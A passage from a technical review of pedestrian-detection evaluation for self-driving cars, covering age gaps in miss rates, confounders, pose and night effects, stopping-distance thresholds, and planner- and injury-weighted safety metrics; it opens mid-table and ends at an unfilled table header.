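| Faster R-CNN | 26.06% | 5.24% | 20.82 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 26.57% | 5.12% | 21.44 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 53.47% | 36.62% | 16.85 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 50.42% | 37.74% | 12.68 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 46.53% | 33.58% | 12.95 | 1.4 |
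| PRNet | 61.25% | 44.69% | 16.56 | 1.4 |
| Average | 43.89% | 23.75% | 20.14 | 1.8 |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. The gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so it is unlikely to come from one unusual model or city.

Li and colleagues report that the average miss rate is 20.14% higher for children than for adults, but this figure is in percentage points. The miss rate for children is 43.89%, which is about 85% higher than the rate for adults. A rate 20.14% higher than the adult rate would be about 28.5%.

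The ratio also varies widely between detectors, which is lost in the average. Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, while PRNet missed them only 1.4 times as often. But Faster R-CNN was still better at detecting children, missing 26% of them compared with 61% for PRNet. Judging detectors by the gap or the ratio alone would favour models that do badly for everyone. A developer should look first at the miss rate for children, then use the gap to see whether improvements in detecting adults have extended to children.

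The last four detectors in the table, which were designed for pedestrians, also raise the average considerably. In the skin-tone test, CSP missed more than 60% of people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, while Faster R-CNN missed about 5%. People that large should be easy to detect, so CSP probably adapts poorly to BDD100K's images. Averages that give such a model the same weight as a working detector are a poor guide to what a well-built car would miss.

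Brandão found a similar age gap in an older generation of detectors. On INRIA, a set of urban photographs, the 24 best methods all missed children at a higher rate than adults, about 1.4 times as high on average. The test was small, with about 40 children and a single annotator, and most of the methods relied on hand-designed image features that deep learning has since replaced. The gap appears in both generations, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one kind of model.

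### Does box size explain the age gap?

Size may explain why detectors miss children more often than adults, because children are shorter and detectors do worse on small boxes. Li and colleagues plotted the box sizes of children, adults, detected people and missed people, and found that both children and missed people tended to have small boxes. They did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image, so we can't tell from the plots how much of the gap comes from size.

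They did check whether the shortage of children had distorted the result, by randomly keeping 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults and recalculating the miss rates. The gap hardly changed. This was expected because a random sample of adults has roughly the same mix of heights and miss rate as the full group, so the check doesn't test the effect of size.

A better test would give the adults the same mix of heights as the children. Suppose an evaluator found these results:

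| Height in the image | Share of children | Share of adults | Children missed | Adults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 pixels | 80% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Over 100 pixels | 20% | 70% | 3% | 2% |

The detector misses 20.6% of the children and 7.4% of the adults, a gap of 13.2 points. If 80% of the adults were in the smaller band, it would miss 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4% of them. Size would account for 9.0 points of the gap, and the other 4.2 would need another explanation, such as children's posture or their scarcity in the training images. With real data the evaluator would use narrower bands, since children may also be shorter than adults within each band.

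The available evidence suggests that size matters a lot, but doesn't show how much. Brandão used the reasonable subset partly to limit the effect of size and still found a gap, though children can be smaller than adults even within that subset. Pathiraja and colleagues placed three child-sized and three adult figures in CARLA, a driving simulator. DETR did worse on the child-sized figures overall, but when the researchers grouped the figures by the area of their boxes, the difference disappeared for those closest to the car. That fits an explanation based on size, but this comparison measured DETR's confidence in its correct detections, not how many figures it missed.

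Even if children's smaller size explained the whole gap in miss rates, a car would still be more likely to miss a child than an adult at the same distance. A child at 25 metres can appear as tall as an adult at 42 metres, and comparing miss rates for the two helps a developer find the cause of the gap and choose a remedy. If the rates are equal, higher resolution should help more than extra images of children. Estimating the risk to a child requires comparing children and adults at the same distance, using lidar or another measure of range.

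### Separating several confounders

*ICON²* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general way to look for confounders without retraining the detector. It applies the method to BDD100K images from New York City, matched to neighbourhood incomes by GPS position. The Faster R-CNN detector's average precision for pedestrians was 38.6 in low-income areas, 37.3 in middle-income areas and 29.7 in high-income areas. These income groups describe the neighbourhoods where the images were taken, not the people in them.

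The method first estimates how large a gap each possible confounder could produce by itself. Suppose a detector scores 50 on fully visible pedestrians and 25 on occluded ones, and that 40% of pedestrians in poorer areas are occluded, compared with 60% in richer areas. Based on occlusion alone, the predicted score would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40 in the poorer areas and 35 in the richer ones. Sudhakar and colleagues repeated this calculation for object size, occlusion, weather, type of scene and time of day, and ranked the five by the spread in predicted scores.

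They then controlled for each factor by comparing like with like, for example occluded pedestrians in poorer areas with occluded pedestrians in richer ones. If the groups' scores move closer together, the factor probably explains part of the gap. The table gives the standard deviation of average precision across the three income groups, before and after controlling for the highest-ranked factor:

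| Class | Highest-ranked factor | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Size | 2.38 | 1.20 |
| Trucks | Size | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| Pedestrians | Occlusion | 4.80 | 4.45 |

Size accounted for about half of the spread for cars and trucks. For pedestrians, occlusion accounted for only about 7%, and controlling for size increased the spread to 5.89. Most of the difference between neighbourhoods is therefore still unexplained. Crowding is one possible cause, since busy pavements make detection harder, but it was not one of the five factors tested.

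Sudhakar and colleagues controlled for one factor at a time because BDD100K had too few examples of most combinations. The method could therefore miss factors that matter only together, such as small size and darkness. It also can't find a cause that nobody has labelled. It is still useful for deciding what to investigate, and an evaluator could apply it to the age gap using height, occlusion and time of day, which are all available from BDD100K's labels.

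### What changes at night

Li and colleagues also separated their results by time of day. These are averages over the eight detectors:

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Women and girls | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Men and boys | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.16% | 44.01% |

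The researchers conclude that darkness makes the detectors' bias worse, but for age this depends on the detector and the measure. The average gap between the miss rates for children and adults rose from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night, but the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.7 because the adult rate doubled. The gap widened for all four general detectors, from 25.2 to 33.4 points on average. For the four pedestrian detectors, which also missed most adults at night, it narrowed from 19.7 to 17.6 points.

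The night results for children also rest on few examples, as every published rate corresponds to a whole number out of 71 children. The rates in rain fit a sample of only 20 children. Three of the pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap in rain, but this means little with so few children, and the average gap was almost the same as in dry weather.

The gender gap appeared only at night, when all eight detectors missed more female pedestrians. The difference was significant for six of the detectors. Height is an unlikely explanation, because women's shorter average height should also have produced a gap by day. Clothing might matter more in the dark, but the researchers did not label it. The gap was clearest in EuroCity's night images and weaker in BDD100K, so it may partly reflect how people dressed or where they stood in the European cities where EuroCity was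 recorded.

Li and colleagues suggest adjusting the brightness and contrast of camera images to make detection fairer. Their comparison can't show that this would work, because the bright and dark images depict different streets and people. Brightening a dark image also can't restore detail that the camera never captured. Running the detectors on the same images before and after adjustment would test the suggestion directly.

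Pathiraja and colleagues could change one condition at a time in the simulator. As they thickened the fog around the same types of figure, detection became worse for both child-sized and adult figures, and the gap between them generally shrank. A smaller gap in bad weather is therefore not necessarily an improvement. Gender and skin tone made little difference in the simulator, but the figures were almost fully clothed and the skin-tone test used only one figure for each category.

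### Side views, closed legs and hidden feet

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied attributes that change from moment to moment. They used 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, all taller than 60 pixels. The labels for each pedestrian mark 17 joints and the direction the person faces. A program used the joints to classify each pose. For example, it counted a person's legs as closed if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close together.

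They tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average, with these differences between slices:

| Comparison | Difference in miss rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Legs closed, compared with legs apart or bent | +6.8 |
| Elbows straight, compared with at least one bent | +4.9 |
| Seen from the side, compared with the front | +3.0 |
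| Seen from the side, compared with the back | +6.3 |
| A lower-body joint hidden, compared with visible | +21.1 |
| An upper-body joint hidden, compared with visible | +12.2 |
| A facial feature or ear hidden, compared with visible | +4.7 |

The side-view result is worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it, as the woman in Tempe was. The effect of hidden legs matters for people behind parked cars, whose head and shoulders may appear first. BDD100K's yes-or-no occlusion flag is too coarse to measure this effect.

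A pedestrian whose legs are together is often standing still, perhaps waiting at a kerb. But a walking person's legs also come together at every step, so some of these misses may last only a few frames. Measuring how long each miss lasts would require video.

Pedestrian size doesn't explain the pose results. When the researchers included only people taller than 110 pixels, every difference stayed in the same direction and most stayed about as large. The side-view gaps grew by more than a point among these pedestrians, who are usually closer to the car.

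With so many pedestrians, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the size of a difference between two rates regardless of the number of people:

*h* = 2 × |arcsin √*m*₁ − arcsin √*m*₂|

By convention, an *h* of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In the pose study, closed legs had an average *h* of 0.16 and a hidden ankle about 0.55. Applying the same formula to Li and colleagues' results gives an *h* of 0.61 for Faster R-CNN's age gap and 0.33 for PRNet's. Faster R-CNN's age gap is therefore about as large as the effect of a hidden ankle, and considerably larger than the average effect of closed legs.

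The confidence threshold affects all these figures. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of pedestrians when the researchers kept every box and 10.8% at a threshold of 0.75. For the small version of YOLOv12, the miss rate rose from 5.9% to 62.0%. An evaluator who doesn't know the car's threshold should therefore report results at several thresholds.

Extra training can also narrow some gaps while widening others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small YOLOv12 further on CityPersons, which reduced its gaps for leg position, elbows and hidden joints. But at a threshold of 0.25, the gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, which a developer who checked only leg position would have missed.

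### Research detectors and production cars

A self-driving company could reasonably object that none of these studies tested its product. Most of the detectors came from public collections and were trained on COCO or CityPersons, while a company can train on far more images from its own cameras. Li and colleagues note that Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform, has used detectors from the YOLO family. That makes the choice of models more realistic, but detectors with the same design can have different training data and make different errors.

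Brandão points out two other differences. Many self-driving cars have lidar, which may detect a child whom the camera misses, and the camera records the same person in many frames as the car approaches. If a detector missed a child in 26% of frames and each miss were independent, it would miss the child in ten consecutive frames about once in 700,000 encounters. But the misses are not independent, because a child who is small or partly hidden in one frame usually still is a third of a second later. Lidar may also have weaknesses, since a smaller body reflects fewer laser pulses.

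The objection is a good reason not to apply the 26% figure or the fivefold ratio to any car on the road, but a weaker reason to assume that production detectors have no age gap. The gap appeared in old and new designs and in several datasets, and it is probably due at least in part to children's smaller size in the image, which affects every camera.

There is little public evidence about production systems because companies rarely publish miss rates by age, and outside researchers usually can't run a company's detector on labelled images. A company could audit its own detector by having people label children in its recordings, measuring their distance with lidar, and publishing the miss rates for children and adults at each distance. For now, outsiders mostly have reports of individual incidents, such as Waymo's report that its robotaxi in Santa Monica detected the child as soon as they began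 to emerge. That child was close to the car, and in Pathiraja and colleagues' simulation the difference in detection between child-sized and adult figures disappeared at close range, so the incident is weak evidence about how well the system detects children farther away.

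## Weighting each error by the danger it poses

A miss rate for children counts a child on the crossing ahead the same as a child on the pavement behind the car, although only the first is in the car's way. Researchers have tried to account for this by scoring only the pedestrians a car might have to brake for, measuring how far an error changes the car's planned path, and estimating how badly a missed person could be hurt. These methods can change which detector looks best, so it matters where their weights come from.

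### How early a car must detect a pedestrian

A car has to detect a pedestrian while it still has room to stop. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate the distance it needs:

distance = *v*² ÷ (2*μg*) + *vt* + 6 metres

Here *v* is the car's speed in metres per second, *μ* is the friction between tyres and road, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *t* is the processing time before the brakes act. The 6 metres consist of a 2-metre safety gap and the 4 metres from the rear axle, where the measurement starts, to the front of the car.

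Feifel and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a processing time of 0.4 seconds. Braking takes 11.8 metres, and the car covers another 3.3 metres during processing. They round these distances up to 12 and 4 metres and add 6 metres, for a total of 22 metres.

For the camera that recorded Cityscapes, a 1.7-metre adult 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall. By the camera formula given earlier, the adult is about 190 × 22 ÷ distance pixels tall at any other distance. A one-metre child is shorter by a factor of 1.7. The table applies both formulas to higher speeds and to a dry road:

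| Speed | Friction | Distance needed | Height of adult | Height of child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.3 | 22 m | 190 pixels | 112 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 0.3 | 45 m | 93 pixels | 55 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 0.3 | 150 m | 28 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 30 km/h | 0.8 | 15 m | 279 pixels | 164 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 0.8 | 25 m | 167 pixels | 98 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 0.8 | 68 m | 61 pixels | 36 pixels |

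The pixel heights are approximate because the camera is ahead of the rear axle. If it were 2 metres ahead, the adult would be 88 pixels tall instead of 93 in the second row, and 26 instead of 28 in the third.

A friction coefficient of 0.3 is typical of packed snow and limits braking to 2.9 m/s², so the first three rows also describe a car that brakes fairly gently on a dry road. A coefficient of 0.8 allows 7.8 m/s². This is near the top of the 4 to 8 m/s² range that *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) takes from driving guidelines.

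Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. At 100 km/h on a slippery road, the car would have to detect a child who is only 16 pixels tall in the image, but even the annotators of the Caltech dataset struggled to identify people under 30 pixels. No realistic improvement in the detector would make that speed safe, so the car would have to slow down.

Cityscapes images are also large, at 2,048 pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which is plausible for BDD100K, an adult 45 metres away would be 38 pixels tall and a child 22. Shrinking the BDD100K frame to 640 pixels wide would halve both heights.

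### Checking the 50-metre figure

*Descriptor*, the thermal-camera paper that gives 50 metres as the detection distance needed at 100 km/h, uses the same camera formula. It calculates that at 50 metres a 1.75-metre adult is 28.8 pixels tall with one of its cameras and 40.8 with the other, and a one-metre child is 16.5 and 23.3. These four figures are correct. For FLIR, another thermal dataset, the paper gives 26.8 pixels for the adult and 11.9 for the child, but the child's height should be 15.3 pixels (26.8 ÷ 1.75).

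The 50-metre stopping distance is optimistic because it assumes constant braking at 7.7 m/s² from 100 km/h and leaves no time for processing, as the paper acknowledges. Adding Feifel and colleagues' 0.4 seconds raises the distance to 61 metres, where the adult is only 24 pixels tall on the first camera and the child is 13.

*Descriptor* takes the speed from a US rule on automatic emergency braking, which it says requires cars to avoid hitting people at 62 mph (100 km/h). In the rule NHTSA issued in 2024, that speed applies to vehicles ahead, and cars must brake for pedestrians only at speeds up to about 45 mph (72 km/h). With the same braking, a car at 45 mph stops in 26 metres, or 34 metres including processing. On the first camera, the adult is 55 pixels tall at 26 metres and 42 pixels tall at 34 metres. The paper's threshold of 29 pixels is therefore stricter than the rule requires for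 pedestrians, but too lenient for a car that drives at 100 km/h and takes time to react.

### Scoring only the pedestrians close to the car

Feifel and colleagues used their 22-metre example to decide which misses matter most. They started with the 2,549 people in CityPersons' validation split and used Cityscapes' pixel-by-pixel outlines to work out how much of each person was visible. They set aside 932 people who were largely hidden by objects or other people. Of the remaining 1,617, they assigned the 348 at least 190 pixels tall to the foreground and the other 1,269 to the background.

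They then trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four designs, from different random starting points. The table gives each design's mean log-average miss rate, first on the usual "reasonable" subset and then on the new groups. In the last column, only "ghost detections" (boxes nowhere near a labelled person) count as false alarms.

| Design | Reasonable subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, ghost detections only |
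|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The designs rank in the same order on the reasonable subset and the background, because most people in the reasonable subset are far from the car. On the foreground, FPN moves from last to second. When only ghost detections count as false alarms, MDLA drops from second to last. BGC leads in every column, so a developer choosing among these four designs would have picked it whichever column they used. Several of the foreground differences are within the variation between training runs.

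Feifel and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.01 to see whether any detector could find everyone in the foreground. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed one person each. Four of the seven used FPN, the second-best design on the foreground, and none used MDLA. The log-average miss rate doesn't show this difference because it averages over stricter thresholds, where every detector misses more people.

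The remaining 37 detectors found all 348 people, though their true miss rates could still be almost 1%. Setting the threshold to miss as few people as possible also produced ghost detections. The detector with the lowest foreground miss rate produced 0.48 per image, or roughly one in every two frames, at the highest threshold that gave that rate. A tracker would have to discard nearly all of them to avoid needless braking.

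The foreground group leaves out some of the people in most danger. Feifel and colleagues define it by height in the image, and a one-metre child reaches the 190-pixel threshold only within about 13 metres of the car. A child between 13 and 22 metres away therefore counts as background, despite being within the stopping distance. They also remove largely hidden people before looking at height, so a child emerging from between parked cars would not count as foreground even 10 metres away. An evaluator with lidar could fix the first problem by using measured distance instead of height. To fix the second, they could add a separate group for nearby, partly hidden people.

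The experiment also covered only detectors chosen in the usual way. For each training run, Feifel and colleagues kept the version that scored best on the reasonable subset. Selecting versions by their foreground score instead might have improved results for nearby pedestrians and changed the ranking.

### Measuring the change in the planned path

Another way to find out whether an error matters is to give it to a planner. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) trains a neural network on nuScenes driving recordings to predict where a car will go next. The network takes as input a map and the boxes around nearby objects over the previous two seconds. For each quarter of a second over roughly the next four seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre-wide cell of a grid.

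To score a detector, they run the planner once with the annotators' boxes and once with the detector's boxes. They compare the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

divergence = Σ *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the probability of a cell given the true objects, *q* is its probability given the detected ones, and the sum runs over all cells. Adding up the divergences for all time steps gives the planning KL-divergence, or PKL. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher values are worse.

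Suppose the planner has only two options, stopping and driving on, and gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% when a pedestrian is on the crossing. If the detector misses her and the probabilities become 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) = 1.15. If it instead misses a man on the far pavement and the probabilities become 88% and 12%, the divergence is only 0.002, although a miss rate would count both errors equally.

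When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the true boxes, PKL rose more for close or fast vehicles, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The standard nuScenes score hardly changed. They also showed online workers pairs of flawed detections that the two scores ranked in opposite orders of danger. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, the workers' choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This is evidence that PKL matches people's intuitions better than the nuScenes score does, but the workers' comments suggest that some misunderstood the task. The study did not test whether PKL predicts crashes.

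PKL has a particular weakness in how it handles pedestrians. The planner's input marks where objects are but not what they are, so a pedestrian differs from a bollard only in the size of the marked area. The planner can learn to avoid both, but it cannot learn that hitting a pedestrian is far worse.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every detector submitted to the nuScenes challenge. PKL and mAP ranked the full set similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. Among detectors with an mAP above 45, the correlation fell to 0.47. PKL therefore adds little for rejecting weak detectors, but it could change the choice between strong ones.

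Their results at night are more troubling. The camera-only detector MonoDIS had an mAP of 30 overall and only 8 at night, yet its PKL was better at night (1.22) than overall (1.79). Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, particularly pedestrians. Errors on an empty street do little harm, so the score improves even though the detector is much worse at finding the objects present. They also report the median PKL across images to limit the effect of outliers, but outliers matter most for safety, and the median would not change if the worst 1% of errors became ten times worse.

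### When a changed path is not dangerous

A fatal error can change the car's path less than a harmless one does. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) compares a car that makes a long detour around a traffic cone that isn't there with one that swerves only slightly and hits a real cone. PKL would penalize the detour more.

Li and Yang propose scoring detections by how they change the utilities a planner assigns to actions, instead of how they change its path. Many planners give each possible action a utility, which is low for collisions and somewhat reduced for discomfort or delay. Li and Yang take the best action given the true objects and calculate how far its expected utility exceeds that of each alternative. They then recalculate these differences for the same action using the detected objects. The score is the largest drop in any of the differences.

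Suppose hitting a pedestrian has a utility of −1,000, braking hard has −5 and driving on along an empty road has 0. With a pedestrian ahead, braking is better than driving on by 995. If the detector misses the pedestrian, braking appears worse by 5, so the score, which is the change in braking's advantage, is −1,000. A phantom pedestrian on an empty road gets the same score, because driving on goes from being better by 5 to appearing worse by 995. An evaluator would need to report misses and false alarms separately, because the miss causes a collision and the phantom causes a needless hard stop.

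Li and Yang's method judges distance better than PKL. They simulated a car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), which needed about 30 metres to stop, then placed a stationary obstacle at different distances and removed it from the car's input. PKL rated failures to detect the nearest obstacles as the worst, while Li and Yang's score rated the failure at 30 metres as the worst, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even if it had detected it. In a separate test, ten human drivers compared pairs of scenes on which the scores disagreed, and agreed with Li and Yang's score over PKL 61% of the time, a modest advantage. The planner came from QCraft, the self-driving company where Li and Yang both worked.

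### Estimating how badly someone could be hurt

Safety scores based on collisions start from the missed person. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* predicts where the car and every labelled object will be during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10%. If an undetected object comes closer than a safe distance, the method treats it as relevant to a collision. It then estimates the impact speed and combines it with the type of road user, because pedestrians and cyclists have no bodywork to protect them. The result is a factor that multiplies the detector's other scores:

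| Likely result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Probably fatal | 0 |

The lowest factor in a frame applies to the whole frame. In the KITTI scene described earlier, the detector matched five of nine objects without a false alarm. Two of the four objects it missed were relevant to a collision. One was the cyclist, whose factor of 0 made the safety score 0 despite a precision of 100%. The researchers had raised the recorded speeds to create a possible collision, so the score illustrates the method rather than a real danger on that street.

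The score can also reverse a ranking based on mAP. On KITTI recordings, Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3, 64 compared with 51, but a slightly lower safety score, 0.46 compared with 0.48. However, a factor of zero hides differences between detectors. A detector that misses one cyclist in a frame and a detector that misses five both score zero if any of the collisions would probably be fatal.

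Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, a later paper from the same research group, replace the four factors with a statistical model of real pedestrian accidents. The model estimates the chance of at least serious injury from the impact speed *V* in km/h and the pedestrian's age *A*:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = −2.9893 + 0.0013*V*² + 0.0286*A*

This makes it possible to extend Li and Yang's example. Suppose the obstacle is a 40-year-old pedestrian, and the car brakes at 4 m/s² after travelling 5.5 metres, which gives the stopping distance of 30 metres:

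| Distance to the pedestrian | Impact speed if detected | Chance of serious injury if detected | Chance if missed completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 46 km/h | 70% | 81% |
| 20 m | 32 km/h | 38% | 81% |
| 30 m | Stops in time | 0% | 81% |

The miss at 30 metres does the most additional harm, which agrees with Li and Yang's score. The miss at 20 metres also matters a great deal because, although the car can't avoid the collision, braking would more than halve the chance of serious injury. Weighting misses only by how close the person is would rank these cases in the wrong order.

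*EPSM* multiplies severity by criticality, which rates how necessary it was to detect the object from 0 to 1. It then gives the worst error in a frame 16 times the normal weight and the second worst 4 times. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested it on 4,995 frames from simulated crashes, using simulated sensors. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974, while the average safety score for objects was 0.697. In one scene, the sensors missed a car approaching from the left. As it came closer, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

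### Weights are judgments

The accident model in *EPSM* has the awkward effect of penalizing a detector less for missing a child than for missing an older person, because older people are more easily injured. At 30 km/h, the model gives a 70-year-old a 55% chance of serious injury and an eight-year-old 17%. If the paper's severity scale is linear below 50%, as it is above, these become severities of 0.44 and 0.14, so the penalty for missing the child is less than a third of the penalty for missing the older person. If the detector misses the child but finds five other equally critical objects in the frame, its safety score is still about 0.91, which the paper classes as "very good".

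The model may be accurate about injuries, but few people would accept a safety score that gives so little weight to a missed child. Detectors already miss children more often than adults, and this weighting would help hide that difference.

The choice of weights is more explicit in other scores. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) introduced a criticality score for each object, and *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes how the score combines the object's distance, whether its path crosses the car's, and the time until they would collide. Safety-weighted recall counts each object in proportion to its score.

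Suppose one pedestrian in the car's path has a weight of 1 and nine on the pavement have weights of 0.05 each. A detector that finds only the nine has an ordinary recall of 90% but a weighted recall of 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 31%. If each of the nine had a weight of 0.2 instead, weighted recall would be 64%. Both weights are defensible, since someone on the pavement may step into the road.

There is no agreed standard for such choices. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, compared several rules on simulated traffic and had to create their own labels for which pedestrians were critical. A common time-to-collision rule flagged only 3% of the critical pedestrians, the safe-distance rule used in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric* flagged 28%, and their new rule flagged 45%. Some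 of the labels came from a similar calculation of where each pedestrian could walk, which probably favoured the new rule, yet it still left out more than half of the critical pedestrians. A safety score built on any of these rules could ignore many dangerous detection failures.

Filtering by visibility has a similar risk. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes an average precision that leaves out occluded objects to focus on those that affect planning, but it is wrong to leave out a child half hidden by a parked van.

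Kaul and colleagues avoid some of these judgments by expressing a miss as the braking it would require, which an engineer can compare with what the brakes can do. For a stationary pedestrian *R* metres ahead and a reaction time *t*, the required braking is *v*² ÷ [2(*R* − *vt*)]. At 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, stopping for a pedestrian 40 metres away requires 2.7 m/s². Stopping for one 20 metres away requires 6.1 m/s², which is emergency braking on their scale.

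Kaul and colleagues tested the method only on cars and trucks. Depending on the detector and dataset, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for danger. But the calculation ignored lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars rated as critical in nuScenes were outside the self-driving car's path, often more than 20 metres to the side. They therefore recommend the method for finding errors to inspect, not for certifying a detector as safe.

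### A planner-based score inherits the planner's faults

If a planner does not respond to a pedestrian in its input, removing the pedestrian does not change its plan, so the miss scores zero. Uber's software in Tempe did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the street unless they were at a crosswalk. A score based on similar software could treat missing a jaywalker as a minor error.

A poor planner can hide the effect of detection errors. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two published planners the true positions of all the objects in the cameras' view. One drove successfully in 89.7% of the test events and the other in only 56.8%. The second planner's failures would have obscured much of the difference between a good detector and a perfect one.

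Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, show that better detection can lead to worse decisions. They ran the same detector at input widths of 320 and 640 pixels and passed its boxes to several driving systems. In one test on 3,376 nuScenes frames, the higher resolution changed the quality of a simple braking controller's decision in only 273 frames. Across the datasets and driving systems they tested, 34% to 62% of the changes that had any effect made the decision worse. In one frame, at the higher resolution, the detector found a bus it had missed at the lower one, but the software wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard for no reason.

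The fault was in the position estimate, and fixing it would have made the extra detection an advantage, so the result doesn't mean that missing the bus was safer. Pham Cong and Luong also found that the same change in detection could count as an improvement with one driving system and a setback with another. A low planner-based score is therefore a reason to investigate the whole chain. A developer who responds by making the detector less sensitive could be removing a correct box to compensate for a fault elsewhere. Li and Yang recommend testing the planner thoroughly before using it to judge a detector, and comparing only scores that come from the same planner.

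### Choosing a distance for a particular car

Feifel and colleagues' foreground group doesn't require a planner, but it depends on their choice of speed. At 50 km/h with the same friction, a car needs 45 metres to stop, so adults between 93 and 190 pixels tall also matter, but the 190-pixel limit puts them all in the background. The limit is more reasonable on a dry road. With a friction of 1.0, which Kaul and colleagues treat as the physical limit for emergency braking, the stopping distance at 50 km/h is again 22 metres, but this leaves no margin for worn tyres or a wet patch.

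An evaluator should therefore calculate the distance from the highest speed and the lowest friction at which the car is allowed to drive. For a robotaxi limited to 50 km/h that also operates in snow, this would be 45 metres. The pixel limit should be the height of a small child at that distance, which is 55 pixels in Cityscapes images, so that the group includes children. It will also include some adults who are farther away, but that is a much smaller problem than leaving children out.

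If evaluators publish the number of people and misses in each band of distance or height, others can repeat the calculation for a faster car or a different road. Planner-based and collision-based scores are most useful for deciding which of those misses engineers should examine first. When a weighted score improves, evaluators should also check the unweighted misses within stopping distance, because changing the weights can raise the score without the detector finding anyone new.

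## Testing rare conditions on purpose

Counting missed pedestrians within stopping distance requires test images with people that close, but ordinary recordings contain few such images in the most dangerous conditions. BDD100K's validation split has 1,007 images of highways at night, but Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, counted only 94 people in them. About two thirds of these people are less than 32 pixels tall when the image is shrunk to 640 pixels wide. The split also has just 13 foggy images, fewer than the 18 estimated earlier.

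Rare events are even harder to find. If a type of event appears in 0.03% of frames, a random sample of 1,000 frames has a 74% chance of missing it. Researchers therefore look for difficult cases deliberately, by picking risky frames from existing recordings, searching driving logs for unusual events, or altering and simulating images. Others try to predict a detector's failures while the car is driving.

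### Choosing frames by risk

In August 2026, Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposed a protocol for choosing which frames to examine when there isn't time to examine them all. Hüger works at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. The evaluator lists dangerous conditions, defines each one as a slice that software can recognise, and gives each slice a weight:

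weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance ÷ detectability

Severity is how bad a miss could be, and exposure is how plausible the condition is where the car drives. Overreliance is the risk that a good average score leads people to trust the detector too much. Detectability is how easily the detector copes with the condition, so harder conditions get more weight. Each frame then gets a risk score:

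risk = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *λu*

Here *w* is a slice's weight, and *z* is 1 if the frame belongs to that slice and 0 otherwise. The optional last term is a constant, *λ*, times *u*, a measure of uncertainty or poor image quality. The evaluator examines the frames with the highest scores.

Hüger asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to suggest conditions, then kept those that simple software could tag. Crosswalks dropped out because the software couldn't recognise them reliably. Hüger applied the remaining six slices to 1,000 frames from Zenseact Open and compared 200 random frames with the 200 at the top of the risk ranking:

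| Slice | Weight | Basis for the tag | All 1,000 frames | 200 random frames | 200 highest-risk frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
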